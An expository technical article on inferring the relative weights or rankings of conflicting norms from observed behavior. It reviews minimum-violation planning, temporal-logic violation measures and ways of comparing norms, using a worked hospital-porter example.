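# Inferring the priorities of conflicting norms by assuming that people minimize rule violations

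## The inference problem and the model of the demonstrator

When a person cannot follow every rule at once, which rule they break is evidence of how much each rule matters to them. A driver who crosses the center line to get around a parked van treats avoiding the van as more important than staying in the lane. Watching many such drivers, with vans of different widths and roads of different kinds, might teach an observer a good deal more than watching one. The inference problem is to determine what an observer can conclude about the relative importance of a set of known norms from a record of behavior that breaks some of them.

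One family of methods infers the priorities of conflicting norms by assuming that the person being observed, the demonstrator, plans to violate the norms as little as possible. How serious each violation is depends on weights or a ranking that the observer cannot see, so the observer looks for the weights that make the recorded behavior most likely. The approach grew out of robotics and uses two of its tools, a logic for writing down rules and a model of a world in which actions have uncertain results.

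### Norms as formulas, the world as a decision process

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about sequences of states. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, facts that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the trolley is in the quiet zone". The usual connectives (¬ for "not", → for "if … then") join them, and four operators add time. G φ means that φ is true now and at every later step. F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step, X φ that it is true at the next step, and φ U ψ that ψ comes true eventually and φ holds at least until then. Three formulas show the range:

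- G ¬quiet: never be in the quiet zone.
- F ward: reach the ward at some point.
- G (quiet → F report): after any visit to the quiet zone, report it sooner or later.

Translating rules into LTL needs care. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) use the until operator to write the rule against talking to humans while they are speaking as "the robot does not talk until the human is not talking". Under the standard definition of "until", this also requires the human to stop talking eventually. A robot that stayed silent forever beside someone who never stopped talking would therefore violate the formula, which is surely not what anyone means by the rule.

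Researchers also disagree about whether LTL suits norms at all. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) uses a paradox about real-life norms to argue that it may not. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replies that the argument works only against one translation, in which "obligatory" becomes "always true" and "permitted" becomes "eventually true". The reply seems right for inferring priorities, because the observer needs only to test whether a sequence of states complies with a rule, and LTL can express that test without a symbol for "obligatory". Kasenberg and Scheutz simply treat every norm on the list as an obligation. This means the logic cannot support complex reasoning about duties, as Kasenberg (2018) concedes in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*.

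The demonstrator acts in a labeled Markov decision process (MDP). The MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, an initial state, and a transition function $T(s, a, s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The labels list the atomic propositions true in each state, so any path through the process gives a sequence of labels against which one can check a formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz replace the usual reward function with norms.

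A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a general policy may depend on the whole history. Following norms often requires a general policy. For example, someone standing in a corridor must make a report if they came through the quiet zone but not otherwise, and their current state is the same in both cases.

### When the norms cannot all hold

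Following the philosophical literature, Kasenberg and Scheutz say that two obligations conflict when both are binding but cannot be fulfilled together. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, one can derive from a single conflict that everything is obligatory, a result called normative explosion. The planning approach avoids this problem because it compares the available courses of action and picks the least bad, rather than drawing inferences from the conflicting norms.

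When outcomes depend on chance, a norm conflict has to be defined in terms of probability. Kasenberg defines it as any situation in which the agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms. A single norm can be enough to meet this definition. The running example in Kasenberg and Scheutz is a vacuum-cleaning robot with a duty to keep all rooms clean at all times, in a house where a human keeps making messes and the robot's battery keeps running down. The robot cannot fulfil this duty even though no other norm opposes it. The definition excludes situations where some course of action has even a one percent chance of full compliance, though what a person does at such odds can reveal their priorities just as well.

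Conflicts between norms raise two problems. The forward problem is to find the behavior with the smallest weighted violation, given the norms, their weights and the world. Kasenberg calls this norm conflict resolution, but in robotics it is more commonly called minimum-violation planning. The inverse problem is to infer the weights from behavior.

Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm as a formula paired with a positive weight. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot has a weight of 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting humans come to harm. In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor. Leaving it for one time step has an expected penalty of 5,001, which is 1 for the dirty room plus 40,000 times 0.125, the probability that the human walks in. Vacuuming it damages the robot for one time step, a penalty of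 only 200, so the robot vacuums up the glass.

Suppose an observer sees the robot do this but does not know the weight on human injury. It could be 40,000, but it could also be 2,000, since 1 + 2,000 × 0.125 = 251, which is still more than 200. One choice gives the observer only a lower bound on the weight. More observations would not reveal the overall scale, because multiplying all four weights by ten leaves every comparison between plans unchanged. The observer can therefore infer only the ratios between weights, and narrowing down a ratio requires situations with different trade-offs between the norms.

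### A porter with two rules

An invented example, small enough to work by hand, has this feature. A hospital porter must bring a trolley to a ward. Norm A, G ¬quiet, keeps trolleys out of the quiet zone, and norm B, G right, keeps them on the right-hand side of the corridor. The porter cannot reach the ward without breaking one of these norms. One route has a single step in the quiet zone and no other violations. The other avoids the quiet zone but has $d$ steps on the wrong side of the corridor. In situation 1, $d$ is 3; in situation 2, $d$ is 6. The analyst watches ten trips in each situation.

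| | Steps on the wrong side if the porter avoids the quiet zone | Trips avoiding the quiet zone | Trips through the quiet zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Situation 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Write $w_A$ for the weight of one step in the quiet zone and $w_B$ for the weight of one step on the wrong side. Going through the quiet zone adds $w_A$ to the weighted violation, and avoiding it adds $d \cdot w_B$, where $d$ is the number of wrong-side steps required. A porter who minimizes weighted violation therefore avoids the quiet zone when $w_A / w_B > d$. This porter mostly avoids it when that takes three wrong-side steps and mostly does not when it takes six, which suggests that the ratio is between 3 and 6.

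If the analyst had watched only the trips with $d = 3$, they could have concluded only that the ratio was above 3. Those trips would have set no upper limit, so the porter might have regarded the quiet zone as inviolable. Trips on days when a fully lawful route was open would not have helped estimate the ratio, because a porter who minimizes violations takes the lawful route whatever the weights are.

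Four of the twenty trips go against the natural reading, and no fixed pair of weights can explain them if the porter minimizes violation perfectly. Such a porter would make the same choice on all ten trips in a situation unless the two routes had exactly equal weighted violations. That tie requires a weight ratio of exactly 3 in situation 1 and exactly 6 in situation 2, so it cannot occur in both. The analyst therefore has to allow for some error in the porter's choices.

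### From robot planners to observed people

Work on the forward problem came first, motivated by self-driving cars. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013), Tůmová, Hall and colleagues considered a car that cannot reach its goal without temporarily breaking a rule of the road, such as staying in the right lane or keeping off the sidewalk. Their algorithm finds a motion that violates only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest time.

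The same circle of researchers published two more papers that year. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended the idea from a discrete map to a vehicle with continuous dynamics. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, attached a reward to each LTL formula and looked for the path with the largest total reward. A path that breaks a rule for one step loses the same reward as a path that breaks it throughout, so this method could not distinguish the porter taking three steps on the wrong side from the porter taking six.

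These planners worked in deterministic worlds, where each action has one result. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended the idea to MDPs, where an unlucky transition can make an agent violate a norm through no choice of its own, and applied it to moral and social norms. In the same year, their *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* addressed the inverse problem with an algorithm (INCR) that computes weights for a set of LTL norms from observed behavior.

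Work on the forward problem has continued. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) has a section on minimum-violation synthesis, and new planners are still appearing. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), an ordinary planner first tries to satisfy every specification, and the minimum-violation planner takes over if that fails. Because the resulting maneuver deliberately breaks rules, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve it. On the inverse problem, Scheutz and Little judge in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that their laboratory's earlier work, including the weight-inference method, was feasible only in small domains.

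### What the model assumes about the demonstrator

The designer of a planner chooses the weights, so nobody needs to ask whether they are the true ones. An analyst who runs the planner backwards is making claims about a person, and those claims depend on four assumptions:

1. The analyst knows the norms.
2. Beyond completing the task, the demonstrator cares only about violations.
3. The demonstrator knows how the world responds to each action.
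4. The demonstrator plans near-optimally.

To know the norms, the analyst needs a correct formula for every norm the demonstrator follows. Suppose the porter also follows an unwritten rule against passing the chapel, and the route that avoids the quiet zone goes past it. The porter would then make some trips through the quiet zone to avoid the chapel, and an analyst with only two formulas would attribute those trips to a low weight on norm A. Kasenberg points out that conflict makes norms harder to learn partly because the observed behavior may be a compromise between inconsistent principles. Some methods try to infer the rules as well. For example, Deane and Ray (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learn constraints from expert behavior and weight them by the order in which the system learned them, so that later constraints can override earlier ones. Taking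 the norms as given makes the problem smaller, but the analyst must then list them correctly.

The assumption about costs is probably the hardest to believe of a real person. Reyes Castro and colleagues designed their car to complete the task first, then minimize violation, and minimize travel time only among the trajectories that do equally well on both. That ordering is a design choice for a car, but for the porter it is a factual claim that haste and tiredness never lead to a broken rule. If six steps on the wrong side also make the walk longer than three do, a porter who cares nothing for the right-hand rule and merely dislikes walking could produce the same shift from eight trips to two. The analyst would then report a weight on norm B that actually measures impatience.

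Knowledge of the world matters because a planner multiplies weights by probabilities. In the broken-glass scenario, the penalty for leaving the glass depends on a weight of 40,000 times a probability of 0.125, and behavior depends only on the product. A person who underestimated the chance of someone walking in by a factor of ten would act as if they gave injury to others a tenth of the weight they really give it, and an analyst who assumed accurate beliefs would infer that lower weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume complete knowledge of the transition function and admit that agents rarely have it in practice.

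The assumption of near-optimal planning concerns the porter's choices, whatever thinking lies behind them. It doesn't require the porter to run the planning algorithm, which takes time and memory exponential in the number of norms. "Near" allows for the four stray trips, which are usually modeled with a single number, the inverse temperature β, that expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the least-violating option. The choice is random when β is zero and always the least-violating option when β is infinite. This model treats every stray trip as a mistake, but a porter who minded the quiet zone more at night than by day might leave exactly the same record without making any mistakes.

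### The steps of an analysis

An analyst with records of the porter's twenty trips first decides how to measure a violation. Counting steps seems the obvious choice here, but the analyst could also count each entry into the quiet zone once, however long it lasts. The analyst then decides whether enough wrong-side steps can outweigh a step in the quiet zone, or whether no number can. After making both choices, the analyst can compute what a porter who minimizes violations would do in each situation under any candidate weights or ranking.

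That computation yields a best route, but the observed trips follow different routes, so the analyst must then use the plan to assign each trip a probability. The analyst fits the model by searching for the weights or ranking that make the twenty trips most probable, and checks which other values do nearly as well. Finally, the analyst tests the fitted model on trips not used in the fitting, such as trips with four or five steps on the wrong side, and compares it with rival explanations such as a dislike of walking.

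## Deciding how to measure the violation of a norm

Each of the porter's twenty trips breaks one of two norms. A trip's violation cost for a norm is a number that measures how badly the trip breaks it, and the trip's violation vector lists its costs for all the norms. For the porter, the vector has two entries, the cost for the quiet zone followed by the cost for the wrong side of the corridor. Some planners include a norm's weight in its cost, but the formulas below leave the weight out, so each one specifies only which ways of breaking a norm are worse than others.

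The choice of measure limits what the analyst can infer, because a weight can only scale a measured violation. If a measure gives two trips the same vector of violations, no set of weights can explain why the porter prefers one of them.

### Broken or kept

The simplest measure records only whether the norm holds. Tůmová and colleagues give a path $\tau$ the sum of the rewards of the formulas it satisfies:

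$$Rew(\tau) = \sum_{i \,:\, \tau \models \varphi_i} rew(\varphi_i)$$

The cost $v_i(\tau)$ is 0 if the path satisfies $\varphi_i$ and 1 otherwise. The rewards a path earns and the rewards it misses add up to the same total for every path, so maximizing reward is the same as minimizing weighted cost, with $rew(\varphi_i)$ as the weight.

A demonstrator who fits this measure has no reason to limit a violation once it has begun. Some norms work this way. For example, someone who promised to keep a secret and then told the whole office has little left to protect. The norm of keeping to the right of a corridor is less likely to work this way.

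For the porter, the vectors are (1, 0) through the quiet zone and (0, 1) around it in both situations, so the model has to predict the same split of trips in both. The observed splits were eight to two and then two to eight, so the best-fitting model predicts that the porter takes each route half the time, which matches neither situation. When a fitted model predicts a constant split but the observed choices shift with the length of the violation, the measure is too coarse.

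The binary measure is still in use, even in the group that developed weight inference. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, adopted it in place of their earlier penalty for each time step of violation. They restrict the norms to safe formulas, such as G ¬quiet, and co-safe formulas, such as F ward. Any violation of a safe formula shows after finitely many steps, as does any satisfaction of a co-safe one. A path scores −1 for a safe formula it has broken, 1 for a co-safe formula it has achieved, and 0 otherwise. Their example is a shopping robot that must not leave the shop with goods it hasn't paid for. The episode ends when the robot leaves, so the duration of the violation has no meaning. The restriction excludes rules such as G (quiet → F report), because no finite stretch of behavior can settle whether the report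 will ever come.

### Counting the steps to delete

Reyes Castro and colleagues measure what they call the level of unsafety. The idea is to delete steps from the path until the remainder obeys the rule, using as few deletions as possible:

$$v_i(\tau) = \min \{\, |I| \;:\; \tau \text{ without the steps in } I \text{ satisfies } \varphi_i \,\}$$

When steps differ in length, the measure of violation is the total duration of the deleted steps instead of their number. The paths are finite, and by convention an empty path satisfies every safety rule, so the measure can never exceed the length of the path.

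The calculation is easy for a norm of the form G ¬quiet, because only the steps in the quiet zone must be removed. The porter's detours score 3 and 6, so this measure can explain the switch between the two situations, with a weight ratio between 3 and 6 as before.

The switch shows that the length of the detour matters to the porter, but not that every step matters equally. A fixed penalty for crossing over plus a small penalty per step would fit the twenty trips just as well. To check, the analyst could look for trips where the direct route takes two steps in the quiet zone instead of one. If the penalties are proportional to steps, the porter should switch somewhere between 6 and 12 wrong-side steps on those trips.

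Under the deletion measure, every wrong-side step counts equally, so ten steps in one stretch are as bad as ten separate lapses. Reyes Castro and colleagues found that this did not suit every traffic rule. Their simulated car had to pass two obstacles in its lane. With a rule against driving in the wrong direction, measured by duration, the car returned to its own lane between the obstacles and then pulled out again. To stop this weaving, they added a rule against crossing the dotted center line, which counted each crossing once, however long it took. The car then stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both obstacles, because the total penalty for doing so was 84.1, against 87.4 for weaving.

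Suppose an analyst watches a human driver stay in the wrong lane between two parked vans. If the analyst measures only time in the wrong lane, staying there is worse than returning at any positive weight, so the driver's choice can only be modeled as a mistake. A penalty for each crossing makes the same choice reasonable.

The measure also determines what an inferred weight means, so a weight reported without its measure is not much use to anyone else. The ratio $w_A/w_B$ is the number of steps on the wrong side that are as bad as one step in the quiet zone. If the analyst records positions twice as often, both counts double and the ratio stays the same. But if norm A is measured by entries into the quiet zone and norm B by steps on the wrong side, only the count for B doubles, and so does the inferred ratio.

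### The unreturned book

Deletion gives strange results for norms that demand a later response. The norm G (borrow → F return) requires anyone who borrows a book to return it eventually. If someone borrows a book once and keeps it for life, deleting the single step at which they borrowed it leaves a life without borrowing, which satisfies the formula, so the violation cost is 1. If they return the book after forty years, the violation cost is 0.

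This can badly distort an inferred weight. Suppose the borrower kept the book for 1,000 steps because returning it would have meant breaking another norm for two steps. Under the deletion measure, the analyst concludes that the weight on returning books is less than twice the weight on the other norm. If every step with an overdue book counts as a violation, the analyst concludes that it is less than 0.002 times that weight, an upper bound a thousand times lower.

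The right bound depends on the borrower. Someone who thinks of keeping the book as a single act, like theft, commits one violation. If the wrong instead continues for as long as the owner lacks the book, the analyst can rewrite the norm as G ¬overdue, which counts each overdue step as a violation. The count then depends partly on how long the analyst kept watching.

The form of the formula can also make the measured violation too large. If a trolley never reaches the ward, its path violates F ward, and only deleting the whole path removes the violation. The deletion measure therefore equals the length of the trip. Failing to return a book is also an omission, but it counts as only a single step. Before fitting anything, an analyst should calculate by hand the measure for a mild, a serious and a permanent violation of each norm and check whether the order is sensible.

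### Discounting later violations

The agents that Kasenberg and Scheutz model act forever. For such an agent, a permanent violation would require infinitely many deletions, and two policies that both violate a norm permanently could not be compared. Their solution is to make later violations count for less. At each step the agent either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending a norm has the same effect as deleting that step when checking the formula. With the weight left out, the cost is

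$$v_i(\tau) = \min_{I} \sum_{t \in I} \gamma^t$$

where $I$ ranges over the sets of steps whose suspension leaves a path that satisfies the norm, and the discount factor γ is below one. The unreturned book remains a problem, since suspending the norm at the moment of borrowing is still enough.

The discount factor γ is 0.99. In one of the paper's scenarios, the vacuum-cleaning robot waits three steps for a puddle to dry, and the violation from the dirty floor totals 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. A violation of weight 1 that lasts forever totals 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A single-step violation counts about half as much at step 69 as at step 0, and 0.37 times as much at step 100.

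These numbers can change what the robot does. In a variant of the broken-glass scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, at the risk of interrupting a phone call. Warning them and leaving the glass there forever has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 100 = 103.96, where 5 is the weight on interrupting, 0.99 is γ, 0.8 is the probability that the person is still on the phone one step later, and 100 is for the permanently dirty room. Vacuuming up the glass still has a cost of 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans the room. If γ were 0.998, the dirty room alone would add 500, and the robot would vacuum with the same weights.

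Suppose an observer sees that second robot vacuum and wrongly assumes that γ is 0.99. If the observer knows the other weights, they have to conclude that the weight on clean rooms is at least 1.96, when it is actually 1.

The same thing happens with a person who doesn't discount. Suppose the porter can either spend one step in the quiet zone now or take $d$ wrong-side steps starting at step 100. The porter chooses the wrong side when $d$ is 4 and the quiet zone when $d$ is 5, so the true ratio $w_A/w_B$ lies between 4 and 5. With γ at 0.99, the analyst counts those 4 and 5 wrong-side steps as 1.44 and 1.79 steps, and so places the ratio between 1.44 and 1.79, less than half its true value.

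An analyst can detect this by fitting early and late conflicts separately, because the inferred ratios will drift with the timing of the violations if the demonstrator doesn't discount. A demonstrator who does discount should put violations off whenever possible, even when waiting brings no other benefit. Discounting makes little difference on short trips. When the violations on both routes begin at step 0, the porter's wrong-side costs are 2.97 and 5.85 instead of 3 and 6.

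Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, and they consider two alternatives to discounting. A fixed horizon ignores everything beyond some final step, which is similarly short-sighted. Averaging violations per step over an endless future ignores all temporary ones, so every one of the porter's trips would score zero. The problem is smaller for an analyst, because records of real people are finite and their violations can be added up without a discount. Duties still open when the record ends, such as returning a book that isn't yet due, remain difficult to measure.

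### Measuring how far a limit is exceeded

The measures so far take no account of how far over the line the porter walks. Signal temporal logic (STL) can, because its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold. If $x$ is the porter's distance to the right of the center line in meters, the keep-right norm becomes G (x ≥ 0). Each formula φ then has a robustness $\eta^{\varphi}$, a number that is positive when the path satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative when the path violates it. For a threshold, the standard version, called space robustness, is simply the margin. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, G takes the smallest value over time and F takes the largest. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* turns this into a violation cost for a path $y$ by keeping only the negative part:

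$$c_{\varphi}(y) = -\min(0, \eta^{\varphi}(y, 0))$$

A porter who strays 0.4 meters over the line has a violation of 0.4. But G takes the smallest value over time, so only the worst moment counts. Three steps at 0.4 meters count the same as six, so the analyst again can't explain the porter's switch. A demonstrator who minimized this measure would walk the whole corridor 0.4 meters over the line to avoid being 0.5 meters over it for an instant.

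The 2026 paper reports the same defect in driving. Two of its example maneuvers pass a broken-down vehicle with the same maximum deviation from the lane. Only one returns to the lane afterwards, but both have the same space robustness. To fix this, the paper proposes a measure that adds a term for the duration of the violation to the spatial margin. A parameter sets how much duration matters relative to distance. The designer of a car can choose that parameter, but an analyst studying a person would have to infer it along with the weights.

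The paper also groups costs into bands, on the grounds that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h is practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. Many drivers seem to think about speed this way, but the analyst has to decide where to set the boundaries between bands.

Moving from LTL to STL lets the analyst measure distance, but the analyst still has to decide what makes one violation worse than another. STL planners are sometimes presented as a way around the arbitrary choices in LTL. According to the same paper, LTL planners depend on violation measures that are not part of the logic, which severely limits their usability. The example of the unreturned book gives this criticism some support. However, the paper also compares eleven robustness measures for STL, and they give different results. When one requirement fails by 100 and another holds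 by 0.1, the standard measure assigns the pair −100, while one that uses averages assigns −50.

### Permissions and duties that follow a breach

Most real codes of conduct contain permissions. Suppose the hospital allows trolleys through the quiet zone in an emergency. Nobody can violate a permission, so adding this one to the list of norms changes nothing. An emergency trip still counts as a violation of norm A, so an analyst who includes such trips will underestimate that norm's weight. The analyst could rewrite norm A as G ¬(quiet ∧ ¬emergency), provided they know every exception in advance.

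Codes of conduct also include rules for what to do after breaking another rule. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. One rule is to keep 10 meters from the vehicles in front and behind. Another is to slow down when the vehicle behind is closer than that, to leave more space in front. Logicians call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has violated another obligation.

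Suppose an analyst knows only the rule about keeping 10 meters and measures violations of it by robustness. The car behind is 6 meters away and the car in front is 10 meters away, so the smaller margin is −4 and the violation is 4. When the driver slows down, the gap in front grows, but this doesn't change the smaller margin, and the violation increases if the car behind comes closer. The driver therefore looks careless about distance, even though slowing down is the right thing to do.

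The analyst can add the missing rule as an ordinary conditional, G (tailgated → slow), and any of the measures will give it a violation cost. But each measure assigns costs to formulas one at a time, so the costs don't show that slowing down is the second-best outcome after a breach. The conditional also holds automatically whenever nobody is tailgating, so only records in which the 10-meter rule is already broken can show how much the driver cares about slowing down.

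In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan point out that Kasenberg and Scheutz handle conflicts between norms in their 2018 planner but don't mention permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld et al.'s method handles both. It combines multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) with restraining bolts. In MORL, an agent learns by trial and error to serve several objectives at once. A restraining bolt is a set of formulas with rewards attached, added to the agent's existing goals.

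The original restraining bolts rewarded an agent for satisfying a formula. AIhub explains that this fails for conditional norms because a rule to stop when pedestrians are at a crossing is satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians, so a car could collect rewards by lingering on empty roads. Neufeld and colleagues therefore write formulas that describe violations, and punish the agent each time it commits one. "Do α whenever β holds" becomes F (β ∧ ¬α). The formula's automaton resets after each violation, so repeated violations also count. When the norms do not conflict, a policy that is optimal for each norm minimizes the discounted number of violations.

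In one experiment, a simulated merchant gathers goods and sells them at a market. One norm forbids entering dangerous areas. A contrary-to-duty norm requires a merchant who is attacked in one to give up the goods. The two norms have separate punishments, 2.9 for entering and 67.7 for keeping the goods. When the only way to the market led through a dangerous area, the merchant went through it, surrendered the goods, and then avoided the next dangerous area.

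A permission is represented as a reward that cancels a punishment. The merchant receives a punishment of 88.1 for cutting wood. A permission to cut wood when carrying none adds a reward of 88.1, but only after 15 time steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second once the permission was in effect, and left the remaining trees alone.

An analyst could borrow this device by allowing negative violation costs for exceptions. But the punishments are poor evidence of how important each norm is. The punishment for keeping the goods is 23 times the one for entering a dangerous area because it has to outweigh the profit from selling the goods. Counting violations as events also only partly solves the book problem. If the book has a deadline, returning it late is a violation, but a book returned one day late and a book never returned both count as one violation.

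### Choosing a measure

The table applies the measures to the porter's detour, assuming that it is one unbroken stretch, begins at step 0 and goes at most 0.4 meters over the line.

| Measure | Cost of 3 wrong-side steps | Cost of 6 wrong-side steps | What matters to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or kept | 1 | 1 | Whether the norm is broken at all |
| Number of crossings to the wrong side | 1 | 1 | How often a violation begins |
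| Steps to delete | 3 | 6 | How long the violation lasts |
| Discounted steps, γ = 0.99 | 2.97 | 5.85 | How long it lasts and how soon it comes |
| Space robustness | 0.4 | 0.4 | The worst moment |

The analyst can sensibly start from the harm that the norm exists to prevent. If all the harm comes at once, as when someone reveals a secret, the analyst should record whether the norm was broken or count the occasions. Noise in a quiet zone does harm for as long as it lasts, so it makes sense to count time steps or seconds. If the danger grows with distance from a limit, as with speeding, robustness is a better fit, but only if the records contain the actual speeds or positions. Different norms can have different measures, as they did for the simulated car. With finite records of behavior, the analyst can reasonably start without a discount and add one only if the timing of violations turns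 out to affect people's choices.

The demonstrator may follow a norm for a different reason than the one behind it, so the analyst should also look for conflicts in which the candidate measures differ. The porter's two situations are already evidence against every measure that treats three steps and six steps as equally serious violations. But they can't distinguish plain counting from discounting. That would require detours of equal length at different points in the trip.

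When a violation seems to have both a fixed part and a part that grows with the length of the detour, the analyst can split the norm into two rules, one against crossing the line and one against being on the wrong side of it. The analyst must then infer an extra weight, which requires records of detours that differ in length but not in the number of crossings. If every detour has one crossing and the same length, many pairs of weights will fit the records equally well.

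## Deciding how violations of different norms are compared

Once the analyst has a measure for each norm, every route open to the porter has a violation vector. When the analyst counts steps, the route through the quiet zone has the vector (1, 0) and the detour has (0, $d$). To decide which is worse, the analyst also needs a rule for comparing vectors. Any such rule is a claim about whether the demonstrator would accept more violation of one norm in exchange for less of another, and on what terms.

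There are three main ways to compare violations of different norms. A weighted sum trades all norms off against each other at fixed rates. Strict priority ranks norms in levels, so that one violation at a higher level outweighs any number at lower levels. A partial order leaves some norms unranked against each other.

### A fixed rate of exchange

The weighted sum gives a trajectory $\tau$ the score

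$$W(\tau) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(\tau)$$

and the demonstrator picks the trajectory with the lowest score. The porter therefore switches routes at $d = w_A/w_B$, or simply at $d = w$ if norm B has weight 1 and norm A has weight $w$.

The constant rate is a strong assumption. A porter who thinks one step in the quiet zone is as bad as four on the wrong side must also think ten are as bad as forty, however long the porter has already been on the wrong side. Suppose a porter instead follows the rule "stay out of the quiet zone unless the detour takes more than four steps". On the trips seen so far, this porter behaves the same as one with a weight of 4. Their behavior would again differ on trips with two steps in the quiet zone, because the rule-follower would still switch at four wrong-side steps, while the porter with a weight of 4 would switch at eight.

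The weighted sum also implies that no norm has absolute priority. However large $w$ is, the porter will go through the quiet zone if the detour around it is long enough.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the demonstrator compares two vectors from the top norm down, and the first difference decides. With the norms numbered in order of importance, $\tau$ is better than $\tau'$ if for some $k$

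$$v_1(\tau) = v_1(\tau'), \;\ldots,\; v_{k-1}(\tau) = v_{k-1}(\tau') \quad\text{and}\quad v_k(\tau) < v_k(\tau').$$

This is the lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. A porter who ranks A strictly above B always avoids the quiet zone, and one who ranks B strictly above A never does, however long the detour is. If an analyst assumes a strict ranking but the porter actually trades off the two norms, the porter's choices will shift with $d$ in a way the ranking cannot produce. The choices in the twenty trips do shift with $d$, but whether this could be due to chance is a question for the fitting stage.

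A ranking can also have several norms on one level. Reyes Castro and colleagues arrange their safety rules in a ranked sequence of sets. Weighted violations add up within each set, and the planner compares the totals set by set. Suppose the hospital has a third norm, C, against bumping into patients. With C alone on the top level and the other two below it, the porter compares the vectors

$$(v_C, \; w\,v_A + v_B).$$

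This porter trades steps in the quiet zone for steps on the wrong side at the rate $w$, but would not bump into a patient to avoid any number of either kind of step. Many people would probably describe their own priorities similarly.

### Leaving some norms unranked

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specifies what its cars should do. A rulebook consists of a set of rules, each with its own measure of violation, and a ranking of those rules that may be incomplete. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the ranking is complete and has no ties, this is again the lexicographic order.

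In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle in its lane. It can stay blocked behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside the lane, or swing out over the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and taking a short path lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle fall in between, and the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other. Staying blocked is therefore the worst option, and the shorter swing is better than the longer one. Squeezing past is neither better nor worse than swinging out, so the engineers are free to choose between them.

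If the porter's norms A and B are unranked in this sense, the two routes are incomparable for every $d$. The model rules out only a route that does worse on one norm and no better on the other, such as one with seven steps on the wrong side when six would be enough.

Being unable to compare two routes is different from being indifferent between them. A porter who was indifferent between one step in the quiet zone and a detour with five steps on the wrong side would prefer the detour if it were cut to four. If the norms are incomparable, the porter would have no preference even if the detour were cut to one step. A partial order permits the observed porter's shift toward the quiet zone on longer detours but does not explain it.

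A partial order is more useful to an analyst as a record of the priorities established by the evidence so far. Censi and colleagues allow three ways of refining a rulebook: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging two rules of equal rank into one, and adding a new rule at the bottom. They prove that none of these reverses a strict preference the rulebook already contained. The merged rule can be a weighted sum of the two violations with positive weights, or any other function that increases strictly with both. An analyst could start with the few priorities nobody disputes and use the records to infer the rest. A norm discovered late is a problem, though, unless it belongs at the bottom. If the porter turns out to rank the unwritten chapel rule above both A and B, the analyst has to revisit every earlier comparison.

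### When a large weight looks like a rank

The models differ clearly on paper, but their predictions for the porter often coincide.

| Model of the porter | $d = 3$ | $d = 6$ | $d = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 4 on A, 1 on B | Avoids the quiet zone | Goes through | Goes through |
| Weight 100 on A, 1 on B | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| A strictly above B | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| B strictly above A | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |
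| A and B unranked | Either | Either | Either |

When each norm is scored only as satisfied or violated, weights can reproduce a strict ranking exactly. Tůmová and colleagues note that it is enough to give the $i$-th highest of $n$ norms the weight $2^{n-i}$. For four norms, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top norm adds 8 to the total violation score and breaking the other three together adds 7, so satisfying the lower norms can never make up for breaking the top one. The same holds for every norm and those ranked below it.

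These weights fail when the measure counts steps. With weights of 2 and 1, three steps on the wrong side already outweigh one in the quiet zone. For two norms, the ratio of the weights has to exceed the largest number of lower-norm violations that can be at stake. For $n$ norms, if two plans never differ by more than $M$ steps on any norm, the weights $(M+1)^{n-i}$ are large enough, because the most that all the lower norms together can contribute is

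$$M \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} (M+1)^{n-j} = (M+1)^{n-i} - 1.$$

Setting $M = 1$ makes the weights powers of two. With three norms and differences of up to six steps, the weights are 49, 7 and 1.

An analyst therefore cannot distinguish a large weight from strict priority by observing choices over a bounded range of detour lengths. If no detour in the records takes more than six steps, weights of 7 and seven million predict the same choices as strict priority. Longer detours raise the lower bound on $w$, but the bound always remains finite. A single deliberate trip through the quiet zone would refute strict priority for A, but if the person makes mistakes, a single trip might not be deliberate.

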